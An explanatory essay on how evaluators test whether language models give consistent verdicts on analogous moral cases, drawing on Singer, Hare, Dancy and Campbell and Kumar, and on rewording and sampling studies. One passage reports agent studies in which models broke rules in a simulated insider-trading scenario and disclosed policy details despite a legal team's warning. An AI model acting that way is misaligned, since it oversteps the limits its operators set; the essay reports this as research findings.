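# Testing whether a language model judges analogous cases consistently

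## How an accepted answer is extended to a new case

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models power chat products like ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them about their obligations to a neighbour or an employer, lawyers ask them about disputes, and companies use them to grade the work of other models. An evaluator can test a model's judgments by comparing them with each other. The evaluator takes the model's judgment about one case, finds a second case that seems to call for the same judgment, and checks whether the model gives it.

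Suppose an evaluator asks a model what a customer should do when a shop assistant gives her too much change, and the model answers that she must return the extra money. The evaluator then asks about a customer who ordered one pair of headphones and received two, and the model answers that this customer may keep the second pair. In both cases the customer gains from someone else's mistake. If that is why the first customer must return the money, then the second customer must return the extra pair, and the model's two answers are inconsistent.

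The case of the change is the *anchor case*, the one in which the evaluator treats the model's judgment as accepted. The headphones are the *target case*, to which she extends that judgment. Both cases involve gain from another's mistake. This is the *assumed feature*, the one she believes justifies the anchor judgment. But the model's answers may depend instead on who bears the loss, since a shop assistant may have to make up a short till out of her own pay, while an online retailer writes off a pair of headphones. Who bears the loss would then be the *operative feature*, the one whose presence or absence actually changes the model's answer. If the evaluator asks the model for its reason, the feature named in its reply is the *stated feature*, which could be the mistake, the loss, or something else.

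### The procedure

1. **Obtain the anchor judgment.** The evaluator asks about the change several times and in several wordings. If "must return it" comes back throughout, she has an *accepted judgment*: an answer to the anchor case that the model gives stably across repeated samples and rewordings.
2. **Name the feature.** She writes down what she thinks makes the anchor judgment right, and she does so before she has seen any answer about the target. Anyone who waits can usually find a feature that makes the two answers look consistent, or one that makes them look inconsistent, whichever she was hoping for.
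3. **Build the target.** She writes a new case in which the feature is present and little else has changed that could matter.
4. **Ask.** She puts the target to the model with the same question and the same choice of answers.
5. **Compare.** She checks whether the verdict carried over.

The inference depends mostly on the third step. "She must return the change" and "he may keep the headphones" concern different people and different goods, so both could be true. They conflict only if one adds a *bridge claim*, the claim that the anchor and target do not differ in any way relevant to the judgment. The evaluator makes this claim, not the model, so a mismatch is evidence against the model only to the extent that the claim is justified.

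Suppose she then shows the model its two answers. It can extend the anchor judgment and say that the customer must send the second pair back. It can withdraw the anchor judgment and say that the first customer may keep the money. Or it can keep both judgments by *distinguishing* the cases, which means naming a relevant difference between them as the reason for judging the target differently from the anchor. Courts do this with precedents they would rather not follow. Each of these replies is coherent, but it would be incoherent to keep both judgments while admitting that the cases have no relevant difference.

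A difference used to distinguish two cases should also matter in other cases, so a distinction is harder to maintain than to make. For example, a model's answer might be that a customer must return excess change because the shop assistant would otherwise have to pay for it. The evaluator can then ask about a self-checkout machine that gives too much change, where that reason doesn't apply. If the model's answer is that the customer must return this money too, the assistant's wages were not the whole reason.

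### Where the procedure comes from

People argue this way without any training in philosophy. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, call it consistency reasoning, which means taking an intuitive response to one case and applying it to others that don't differ from it in a morally relevant way. A parent who catches a child taking a classmate's toy asks how she would like having her own toy taken. A friend who knows you love dogs points out how factory farms treat pigs. When you reply that dogs are intelligent, she tells you a story about how intelligent pigs are. Kumar and May stress that the process is typically social, and in both examples someone else supplies the second case. The friend also answers the difference you propose. In a test of a language model, the evaluator supplies the second case and answers the differences the model proposes.

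The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar set out the steps in 2012, in a model they call moral consistency reasoning. The model draws on the psychological theory that the mind has two systems, one fast, automatic and emotional, the other slow and deliberate. The stock example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer argued that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it means muddy clothes. By the same reasoning, he argued, people in rich countries ought to give up new clothes and much else to keep distant strangers alive.

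In Campbell and Kumar's first step, people have two fast responses. Most feel at once that they must save the child in the pond, but feel no such duty towards the starving child abroad. In the second step, they use the slow system to recognise that the cases are alike but their responses differ, and to look for a difference between the cases that would explain this. Distance is the obvious candidate, but people can use the slow system only to suggest it, and the fast system has to react to it. If distance by itself produces no reaction, the third step follows, in which people feel the inconsistency as discomfort and want to be rid of it.

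In the fourth step, a person can resolve the clash by giving up the less tenable response or by proposing a new difference between the cases. Singer expected his readers to give up their verdict on the famine. Someone who keeps both responses despite the clash must, in Campbell and Kumar's words, "give up any semblance of having a good reason for either". If the person proposes a new difference, then in the fifth step someone describes a new case to test it, and the process starts again from the first step.

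Singer's essay goes through this process more than once. On distance, he allows that we may be better able to judge what a neighbour needs and to provide it, which would be a reason to help the neighbour first. He then denies that this reason still applies, because relief organisations with observers on the spot can direct aid to Bengal almost as effectively as to the next street. Distance therefore mattered, if at all, only as an indication of how well we could help.

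The next objection is that the passer-by at the pond is alone, while millions of people could help the refugees. Singer responds by adding other people around the pond, no further away than the passer-by, who have noticed the child and are doing nothing. He thinks it absurd to say that this makes the passer-by less obliged to go in, though he grants that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when others do nothing too.

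A more careful version of the objection is that if everyone in my position gave £5, the relief fund would have enough, and since I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my position, I need give only £5. Singer answers that the conclusion leaves out the argument's "if". I would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave that much, but not everyone will. He concedes that one owes less if others have already given or can be expected to, a point the bare pond case does not bring out. An evaluator who recorded the feature as "other people are present" would miss the difference between idle bystanders, who on his view change nothing, and bystanders who are already helping, who change a good deal.

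Singer's argument doesn't fit this procedure exactly, because he states a general principle first (if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it) and then applies it to the pond. Kumar and May therefore discuss him under reasoning from principles, which they treat separately from consistency reasoning. In the classroom, however, he starts with the case. *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1997) describes how he asks his students to imagine passing the pond on their way to the university, where rescuing the child would mean wet clothes and a missed class. The students unanimously say they have an obligation to save the child. Getting that answer, before anyone has mentioned famine, is the first step of the evaluator's procedure. Her second step, naming the feature, falls somewhere between reasoning from principles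 and consistency reasoning, because it commits her to less than a full principle but more than a sense that the cases are alike.

### A change of mind

Campbell and Kumar take their illustration from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a British-trained Norwegian commando, was the only member of his party to escape after a German vessel attacked their boat in March 1943. He fled through the mountains, went snow-blind and nearly died before a Norwegian family took him in. The source is David Howarth's 1955 book, and a Kirkus Reviews notice of it names his rescuer as Marius.

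In the philosophers' telling, Marius's mother pitied and admired Baalsrud, but she knew that the Germans would kill the whole family if they found him there. Very reluctantly, she told the others that it would be moral madness not to hand him over. Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive at their door. The thought of that family surrendering her son repelled her. She could find no relevant difference between the two situations, so she concluded that they had to do all they could for Baalsrud, whatever the risk.

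Her firm judgment about Oslo was the anchor, and Baalsrud's case was the target. Marius built his case well. The most obvious difference between him and Baalsrud is that he is her son. If he had asked whether she would hand *him* over, she could have said that a mother owes more to her own child than to a stranger. But he asked about another family, to whom he would be a stranger, just as Baalsrud was to her. Kinship therefore doesn't distinguish what that family would owe Marius from what hers owes Baalsrud.

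She had other coherent replies. Campbell grants that, despite her love for Marius, she could have said the Oslo family would have to give him up. She could also have distinguished the cases, for instance by arguing that a fugitive is easier to hide in a city. But she could not coherently keep both views while seeing no relevant difference between the cases. Campbell and Kumar call her position a practical inconsistency because the two responses, though about different cases, would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were identical.

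How often people reason this way is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* counts the model among the more optimistic reactions to evidence that arbitrary factors, such as the order in which people consider two cases, influence their moral judgments. The supporting experiments use two scenarios in which one person dies so that five may live. In one, the agent pushes a man to his death, and in the other, the agent pulls a switch that diverts a trolley. People who judge the push first are more likely to judge the switch the same way. Kumar and May take this as a sign of consistency reasoning, in which people infer that if the push is wrong, so is the switch.

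*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a critique in the journal *Philosophical Explorations*, finds that support weak. None of the experiments that Campbell and Kumar cite were designed to test consistency reasoning, and other psychologists have evidence for rival explanations of the order effect. The effect is also small. In the experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, reading the push case first moved the average rating of the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale.

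The critique seems right that the psychology is unproven, but this matters less for the procedure, which keeps the structure of Campbell and Kumar's account and leaves out the feelings. A language model that answers two questions has only performed the first of their steps twice. The evaluator notices the conflict between the answers and constructs the further cases, so the procedure doesn't depend on whether the language model has anything like the discomfort in the third step.

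### Putting the cases to a language model

Evaluators use this method mostly where they have no answer key. Arithmetic tests come with the right answers, and a computer can run a piece of code to see if it works, but there is no comparable way to check whether a customer may keep a second pair of headphones. An evaluator could poll the public, but that would measure agreement with the public. Comparing two answers is less demanding, because a bridge claim is sometimes easier to defend than a verdict. People who disagree about whether the customer may keep the headphones can still agree that their colour makes no difference. However, a model can pass the test while being consistently wrong, for example by letting every customer keep everything.

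The *prompt* is the text the model receives. Here it would contain a description of the case, the question, and usually an instruction to choose between fixed answers such as "must return it" and "may keep it". The model computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software then draws one at random, using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each complete answer is a *sample*. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield "must" in one sample and "may" in the next.

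A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At temperature *T*, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the verdict depends on a single word, and at temperature 1 the model gives "must" a probability of 70% and "may" 30%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "must" rises to about 84%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 60%. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely word, so the answer is "must" every time and repeated runs don't reveal the 30% probability of "may". In practice, small numerical differences between runs can still change the answer at temperature 0, and some providers do not let users change the setting. When a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, chance also affects the reasoning, so the calculation for a single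 word no longer describes the whole answer.

This affects the comparison because a model's verdict can change even when the case doesn't. With the 70% and 30% above, two samples from the same prompt disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The *noise floor* is the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the evaluator asks the same case again. The *flip rate* is the share of case pairs on which the verdict changes, and it means little until it is compared with the noise floor. If a model changes its verdict on 42 of 100 pairs, and would also change it on 42 of 100 repetitions of a single case, the evaluator has learned nothing about how it treats analogies.

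A model's verdict should sometimes differ between two cases. In an *invariance test*, the difference between the cases should not affect the judgment, as when the headphones are black in one and white in the other. In a *directional test*, the difference should move the judgment in a known direction. If the retailer writes to say that the customer is welcome to the second pair, "may keep it" should become more likely, and a model whose verdict stays at "must return it" fails the test. The case about the change and the case about the headphones form an invariance test for an evaluator who accepts the bridge claim between them.

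She also has to decide whether the model sees both cases together. A *separate session* is a fresh conversation whose prompt contains nothing from the earlier one. A model keeps no memory between sessions unless the product saves earlier text and adds it to the prompt, so what the model said about the change cannot affect its answer about the headphones in a separate session. Within a single conversation, the first answer is part of the text that the model is continuing, and the second may match it for that reason alone. Something similar seems to be true of people. In two experiments with 500 and 274 participants, Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo's group varied how easily their questions brought the relevant knowledge to mind, and found individual participants who held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The results supported the view that people make their beliefs consistent when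 they can access both at once, but do not check everything they believe against everything else.

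## When a judgment about one case commits its holder to another

An evaluator who objects that the model lets one customer keep the headphones but makes another return the change is relying on an argument:

1. The model judges that the customer with too much change must return it.
2. Judgments of this kind hold in virtue of features of the case. If she must return the money, something about her situation makes that so.
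3. The two cases do not differ in any feature that bears on the judgment. (This is the bridge claim.)
4. So the model is committed to judging that the customer with two pairs of headphones must return one.

The first premise is a claim about the model's behaviour, and a model's answers are random draws. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, therefore estimate the probability that a model makes a given choice, along with its uncertainty and its consistency. Their survey includes 680 scenarios in which the right choice is not obvious. An evaluator can extend the judgment "must return it" to the headphones if the model gives that answer in 98 samples out of 100, but not if it does so in only 55, because then it has hardly accepted the judgment.

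### Why features matter at all

The second premise owes most to the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argues that nobody can sensibly call St Francis a good man and then say that another man, who did exactly the same things in exactly the same circumstances, differed from him only in not being good. Goodness depends on the other facts about a person, so two people can't differ in goodness alone. Philosophers call this dependence *supervenience*.

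*Universalizability*, a main theme of Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is the matching demand on the speaker. Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same of everyone whose situation has the same universal features, which are those one can describe without naming a particular individual. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. B wants to say that he ought to have A locked up. But then he has to accept that C ought to have him locked up, and he finds that he can't. He can't exempt himself by saying "because it's me", since that refers to a particular individual. The argument works even if C doesn't exist, because B can imagine being in A's position.

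Supervenience leaves open which features count. Suppose that cases vary in only three yes-or-no respects: whether the shop made a mistake, whether an employee bears the loss, and whether the goods are headphones. That makes eight possible cases. Each can receive "must return it" or "may keep it", so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging all eight. All 256 satisfy supervenience, because each gives identical cases identical verdicts. If the evaluator claims that it makes no difference whether the goods are headphones, there are only four kinds of case and 2⁴ = 16 ways of judging them. Her bridge claim therefore rules out 240 of the 256 patterns that supervenience allows.

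Hare distinguished universality from generality. A rule that customers must return excess change on weekdays in shops with green doors is very specific, so it isn't general, but it is universal because it mentions no individual. A model that followed this rule would satisfy Hare's requirement.

An evaluator measures the noise floor by asking about the same case twice, so she needs no bridge claim. If the verdict changes, that is close to a pure violation of supervenience. If the model's judgment is instead taken to be its whole probability distribution, say 70% "must" and 30% "may", then the judgment is the same both times and there is no violation. But then the distribution is also what ought to carry over to the headphones, so the evaluator needs to compare rates rather than single answers.

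An evaluator can test a model's consistency without taking a position on whether there are moral truths. She needs the model's verdicts to depend on the case, which anyone who asks for advice about a case already wants. Moral truths would supply one clear reason to want consistency, since at least one of two contradictory judgments is false. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has suggested that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. Queloz (2025) asks whether this holds for normative subjects such as ethics. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone should systematise moral judgments, as a scientist fits a curve to data, if there is no moral reality for the curve to match. He guesses that ethics is an especially general form of deciding what to do. Hare would have been comfortable with that, since he thought that moral judgments prescribe rather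 than describe, and he derived universalizability from the meaning of "ought".

### The bridge claim under pressure

Apparent contradictions often disappear when someone fills in the context. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models hold consistent beliefs on questions of value, gives the example of "democracy is better than monarchy" and its reverse. A person could believe both about different contexts, but could not rationally believe both about the political system for the United States today.

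Jonathan Dancy's *holism* about reasons makes the bridge claim harder to defend. Holism is the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from a friend and then finding out that the friend stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy says that here it is no reason at all, rather than one that the library's claim outweighs.

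The feature the evaluator assumed can also count differently from case to case. Gaining from someone else's mistake is a reason to return the change, but it isn't a reason to spare a queen that a chess opponent has carelessly left undefended, since taking it is how one is supposed to play. So the evaluator has to show both that the change and the headphones share the feature and that nothing in the second case alters how it counts.

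In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy separates the features that favour an act from the enabling conditions that allow them to do so. If I promise to do something, my promise is a reason to do it. It gives me that reason only if nobody forced me to make the promise, but the absence of force isn't a second reason to do what I promised. The bridge claim has to cover such enabling conditions as well as the reasons, and there is no obvious end to the list.

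Holism doesn't refute the argument, though, because Dancy accepts that two cases alike in every relevant respect, enabling conditions included, call for the same judgment. His view instead casts doubt on the usual evidence for the bridge claim, which is that both cases share a striking feature. An evaluator could reply by writing the conditions into the feature, as in "gain from another's mistake, in an exchange that neither party treats as a contest". The longer description may count the same way everywhere, but the evaluator would have to know all the exceptions in advance to write it.

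I think most evaluators would find it better to reply with a weaker, *defeasible* version of the argument, whose conclusion further information can overturn. The evaluator has looked for a relevant difference and found none, so the model should either judge the headphones as it judged the change or name a difference that she missed. Dancy's view is compatible with this version, because he allows that some features count in a certain way by default, unless something in the case interferes.

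If we assign probabilities to moral claims, we can calculate how much a doubtful bridge claim constrains a judge. Let *a* be the probability that the first customer must return the change, *b* the probability that the bridge claim is true, and *c* the probability that the second customer may keep the headphones. At least one of these claims is false, so their probabilities of being false, 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and 1 − *c*, must add up to at least 1. Therefore, *a* + *b* + *c* cannot exceed 2.

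With *a* and *b* both at 95%, *c* can be at most 10%, so a judge who lets the second customer keep the headphones has made a mistake by her own standards. If *b* is only 50%, *c* can be as high as 55%, so she can be almost certain about the change and still reasonably think "may keep it" is the better answer about the headphones. An evaluator who is only 50% confident in her own bridge claim should not count that as an inconsistency.

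### Two kinds of inconsistency, and no instruction about which judgment to drop

Claims are *formally* inconsistent when they can't all be true, whereas Campbell and Kumar's *practical* inconsistency is a clash between responses to different cases. The Norwegian mother's position fits both descriptions. In the formal description, she held four beliefs: that the family should surrender Baalsrud, that the family in Oslo should not surrender her son, that the cases had no relevant difference, and that people should judge such cases alike. Any three of these can be true together, but not all four. In the practical description, she was prepared to do to Baalsrud what she could not bear anyone to do to Marius. She could feel that clash without formulating the last two beliefs.

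An evaluator can try to turn a language model's practical inconsistency into a formal one by asking it whether the cases differ in any way that matters. If its answers are that they don't, and that such cases call for the same verdict, then its answers and its verdicts contradict each other without the evaluator having to supply the bridge claim that links the cases.

An *agent*, a model connected to software through which it can act, may make no statements to compare. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak at an industrial site it monitors. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions prohibit this without a manager's approval. Its choice whether to enter the intervention code is treated as its verdict. If it enters the code under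 one wording of the scenario and waits under another, it has asserted nothing false, but it could not do both in a single emergency.

Whatever the kind of inconsistency, the argument doesn't determine which judgment should go. Its conclusion, "The model is committed to judging that the second customer must return the headphones", is misleading because it sounds as though the verdict on the change were fixed. The premises support only a weaker requirement, which philosophers call *wide-scope*, not to combine the verdict on the change, the bridge claim and the opposite verdict on the headphones. Dropping any one of the three satisfies it. Similarly, a reader could escape Singer's conclusion about famine by deciding that the passer-by may leave the child in the pond. Most readers don't, because they are far surer about the pond than about the famine.

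People can consider how confident they are in a judgment when deciding whether to revise it. For a model, calling the first, or anchor, judgment "accepted" means only that the model gives it consistently, and a consistent judgment can be wrong. Suppose a model says in every sample that a customer must return a penny of excess change by the next train, at her own expense, and then sensibly tells another customer not to bother about a stray paper clip. An evaluator who records the second answer as the error is assuming that the first is correct, which the argument doesn't establish.

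### What it would be for a model to have a commitment

A model that begins each session afresh has no memory of having judged the anchor case. That alone doesn't settle whether the earlier judgment still commits it, since a person who forgets a promise is still bound by it. But the person who forgot the promise is the same person who made it. A language model is a set of numbers, called *weights*, that training has fixed and that software may be running in thousands of conversations at once. It isn't obvious what in this arrangement an earlier answer could bind.

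The commitment may be a disposition. The model's weights stay the same between sessions, and they may give it a standing tendency to require repayment whenever, say, an employee would bear the loss. If so, the four-step argument is a prediction about the model's next answer. Libert and colleagues question whether such a tendency exists. Their results fit the hypothesis that a model has an underlying policy, by which they mean a mapping from situations to verdicts, and that wording and other surface details disturb it. The results equally fit the hypothesis that the model has no policy beyond the scattered verdicts themselves.

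Any disposition a model has can also depend on its settings. In a simulated insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues ran each model 300 times at each of several temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature, with violation rates indistinguishable from zero. One can reasonably describe how those two models are disposed to act in this scenario without specifying the temperature, but a description of DeepSeek's disposition has to include the temperature and probably the rest of the configuration.

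The dispositional reading also has the odd consequence that a model violates nothing when it judges the headphones differently. If commitment is only a disposition, the model simply lacked the disposition the evaluator attributed to it, just as a glass that survives a fall was less fragile than someone thought. This is useful to know about the model, but it doesn't count as a criticism of it.

A criticism of inconsistency has to start from the people who rely on the system. Suppose a retailer's support chatbot tells one customer that she may keep an extra pair of headphones and tells another, in the same position, that he must send his back. He has a fair complaint, and he would have the same one if two human clerks had given those answers, neither knowing what the other had said. Judges are in a similar position when they follow precedents set by other judges. The obligation to treat like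 cases alike belongs to the court or the shop, so it doesn't depend on what any one judge or clerk remembers. On this reading, the company that deploys the model has the commitment and keeps or breaks it through the model.

How much this norm demands depends on how the model's verdicts are used. Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* compares inconsistent standards to the command "Open the window but don't open the window", which leaves the listener at a loss. A user who gets opposite verdicts on her own case is in the same position. If two strangers with similar cases get opposite verdicts, each still has a clear answer, although one of them may have grounds to feel unfairly treated. When a novelist asks for a dozen moral verdicts for a dozen characters, nobody is relying on the verdicts to agree.

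On the most modest reading, a commitment is just something the evaluator records. She writes down the anchor judgment, her bridge claim, and the verdict on the target that would fit them. If the model gives a different verdict, she records a mismatch. This reading assumes nothing about what persists inside the model or about who would be harmed. But a second evaluator who thinks it matters who bears the loss will keep a different record for the same answers.

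Evaluators can test a model's consistency by recording its judgments and what those judgments commit it to, but they go wrong when they conclude more than this record supports. To predict what the model will say about a third case, they also need evidence of how it is disposed to judge such cases. To claim that the system has treated someone badly, they need to show that the person was entitled to rely on it.

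### Whether a model should always be consistent

Even when an evaluator finds a real mismatch, the model may have been right to produce it, according to Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), written for ICML. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, inconsistency can sometimes be both justified and desirable. They conclude that consistency is a defeasible norm, which a model may depart from when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and those reasons are transparent. They consider benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good misguided and possibly counterproductive.

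Researchers use the word "consistency" for different things. In *VAL-Bench*, it means not endorsing contradictory beliefs, while Libert and colleagues focus largely on whether verdicts stay the same when the wording changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, include agreement between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. A model could have any one of these kinds of consistency and lack the others.

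Many apparent cases of justified inconsistency are actually cases of distinguishing, and people who accept the four-step argument should not object to them. Cases where the judge cannot name a difference are more interesting.

Someone who judges two options morally equal is committed to the same judgment in the next such case, but not to the same choice. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus imagines identical twins in danger when a rescuer can save only one. A rescuer who would save the first twin today and the second tomorrow has not contradicted herself, because both times she judges that she may save either. An evaluator who lets the model answer only "save the first" or "save the second" will record a changed verdict if the model switches its choice, even when it still judges that either is permissible.

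Unresolved doubt can also lead a judge to give inconsistent answers. She could consistently think it two-thirds likely that the customer must return the change, two-thirds likely that the other customer may keep the headphones, and two-thirds likely that the cases don't differ in any relevant way. At most two of these claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and here they add up to exactly 2. But if she had to answer yes or no to each, she would say yes to all three, and those answers can't all be true. Making her answers consistent would require her to overstate her confidence in at least one of them, so it would be better for her to say how unsure she is.

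Transparency is the difficult part of the proposal when sessions are separate. A customer who reads "you may keep the second pair" doesn't know that another customer was told to return hers, so he can't ask why the answers differ. The model would have to give a reason with every verdict, whether or not it departed from an earlier one. If the answer is "You may keep it, because the retailer rather than an employee bears the loss", a reader can at least apply the same reason to other cases. This helps only if the verdict depends on the stated reason, which has to be tested separately.

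People who treat consistency as a requirement usually start from its place in ethics. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, point out that the main schools of moral philosophy all presuppose some form of it. Duty-based ethics requires universalizability, outcome-based theories require a stable ordering of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character. Each assumes that an agent's commitments don't vary *arbitrarily* between equivalent situations. But Stenseke and his co-authors can accept this assumption, since they defend departures from consistency that have a reason.

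The experiment in *Incoherent by Design?* doesn't show which side is right either. Nokhiz and colleagues gave three fairly small models three versions of a question about each scenario and asked them to answer within one school of ethics at a time. They translated the replies into logical formulas using Google's Gemini and human annotators, compared the formulas in pairs, and found contradiction rates as high as 78%. However, they framed the versions to reflect what they call "slightly different moral tensions". If the tensions really differ, some of the contradictions may be distinctions that a careful philosopher would also draw.

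Libert and colleagues give the best reply, because they allow for justified differences. They ask for a policy that stays the same while the morally relevant features do and responds when those features change. They describe this as a minimum requirement for following any moral standard. In one of their scenarios, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing and in 2% when it would take half of her monthly pension. Their test for sensible responses to rising stakes doesn't penalize this change, because the recommendation rate falls steadily as the price rises.

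They then reworded each scenario five ways while keeping every morally relevant feature and every number the same. With the stakes held fixed and 100 runs for each wording, two wordings of the same scenario could produce verdict rates up to 99 percentage points apart. Sampling noise can't explain such a gap, since the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one of the three scenarios. A difference in wording is not a recognisable moral reason for a different verdict, and being transparent about it would not make it a better one. Three scenarios are too few to show how common such gaps are, but Stenseke and his co-authors give no grounds for excusing gaps of this kind.

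The two positions conflict more sharply over decisiveness, another of the study's measures. A model scores lower on it as its verdicts approach an even split. Libert and his co-authors designed every scenario to have two morally defensible options. If both really are permissible, a model that picks each half the time may be like the rescuer with the twins. They object that such a model is unpredictable, and that two people in the same situation would get opposite treatment. This is a good objection for the people who rely on the system, but it doesn't show that the model has contradicted itself.

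Libert and colleagues also concede that firmness is the easiest way to score well on several of their measures, so optimising for the score could push models towards rigid rule-following. One of their results may illustrate this. In a scenario about a financial service's data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details in nearly every run, which earned it a perfect score for decisiveness. In a variant, the legal team tells the agent that its internal documents contain errors, and the customer says he would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet often gave him the details anyway. For now, Libert and colleagues recommend using the measures to check models, not as a reward in training.

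## Establishing that the model accepts the first judgment

The argument from the change case to the headphones case assumes the model judges that the first customer must return the money. One answer is weak evidence for that, because a model that answers "must return it" only 55% of the time will still probably do so on the first try. A model can also give the same answer every time for the wrong reason, such as favouring whichever option comes first. The evaluator therefore repeats the question, then rewords it, reverses the options, and changes the instructions around it. She starts with repetition because she needs to know how much the answers vary by chance before she can interpret the other checks.

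### Repeating the question

Verdicts can still vary at temperature 0, and how much depends on the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four models each graded other models' answers ten times at temperature 0, with the model versions fixed. The share of items whose verdict changed ranged from 0.13% for Anthropic's Haiku to 5–10% for its larger Sonnet 4.5.

The number of repetitions needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to model graders 50 times and found that a single judgment differed from the consensus about 14% of the time. A majority vote over 11 samples matched the consensus 95% of the time, though the most variable questions needed 15 or more. Samples of this size are enough to identify the verdict the model usually gives, but more are needed to show that the model almost always gives it. If the model answers "must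 return it" 15 times out of 15, its true rate of giving that answer could still be as low as 82%, since a model with that rate would do so about one time in twenty. After 30 out of 30, the true rate could still be as low as about 90%.

Researchers also measure the noise floor in different ways, which give different numbers. For the model that answers "must" 70% of the time, the 42% given earlier is the rate at which two samples disagree. A single sample differs from the model's usual answer 30% of the time, and three samples don't all agree 63% of the time. An evaluator who measures the flip rate one way and the noise floor another can miss a real effect or find one that isn't there.

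A researcher comparing answer rates can measure the noise in percentage points by asking the same questions twice. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its unmodified questions, and the rates moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the set of questions. The influences under study moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points, which is too much for chance to explain.

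*Normalized entropy* summarises how widely a model's answers to one question are spread. If there are *K* possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of samples that give verdict *k*, then

NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The value is 0 when every sample gives the same verdict and 1 when the samples are spread evenly over all *K* possible verdicts. With five possible verdicts, if 14 of 15 samples give one verdict and the other gives a different one, the value is 0.15. A 70/30 split gives 0.88 with two possible verdicts but 0.38 with five, so an evaluator can't use the same cut-off for answer formats with different numbers of verdicts.

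### Rewording the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest study of rewording covered here. It uses 2,939 everyday dilemmas that people posted between January and March 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where strangers decide who is to blame in a quarrel. The five possible verdicts were that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information.

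They put each original dilemma to four models three times and took the majority verdict as the reference. Then they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each one in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, retelling the story in the first person without the forum's slang or in the third person about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The four models gave 129,156 judgments on the rewritten versions.

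| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after change of point of view | Flips after persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate under surface edits lies largely within the models' self-disagreement of 4% to 13%. This is too generous to the models, because the two rates are measured differently. The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, while the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three. The matching noise floor would be how often one more run of the *original* differs from that majority, which is only about one-third to two-thirds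 as high. (If each run has a small chance *q* of departing from the model's usual verdict, about 3*q* of the triples are not unanimous, but a new run differs from the majority only about *q* of the time. For a model split evenly between two verdicts, the two rates are 75% and 50%.) The matching noise floor therefore averages somewhere between 3% and 6%, and is below 3% for GPT-4.1, so surface edits probably did change some verdicts.

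Some of those edits may have changed more than they should have. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten dilemmas and agreed that the central conflict survived in every one. However, one reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8, mostly minor ones such as a shift in tone.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, and 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdict through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. However, the answer labels changed too. A model judged the original in the forum's terms ("You're the Asshole") and the first-person version in terms such as "At fault". Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so the 24.3% doesn't measure the effect of point of view alone. Point of view may also be a legitimate cue, since a narrator's own account is a different kind of evidence from a neutral report.

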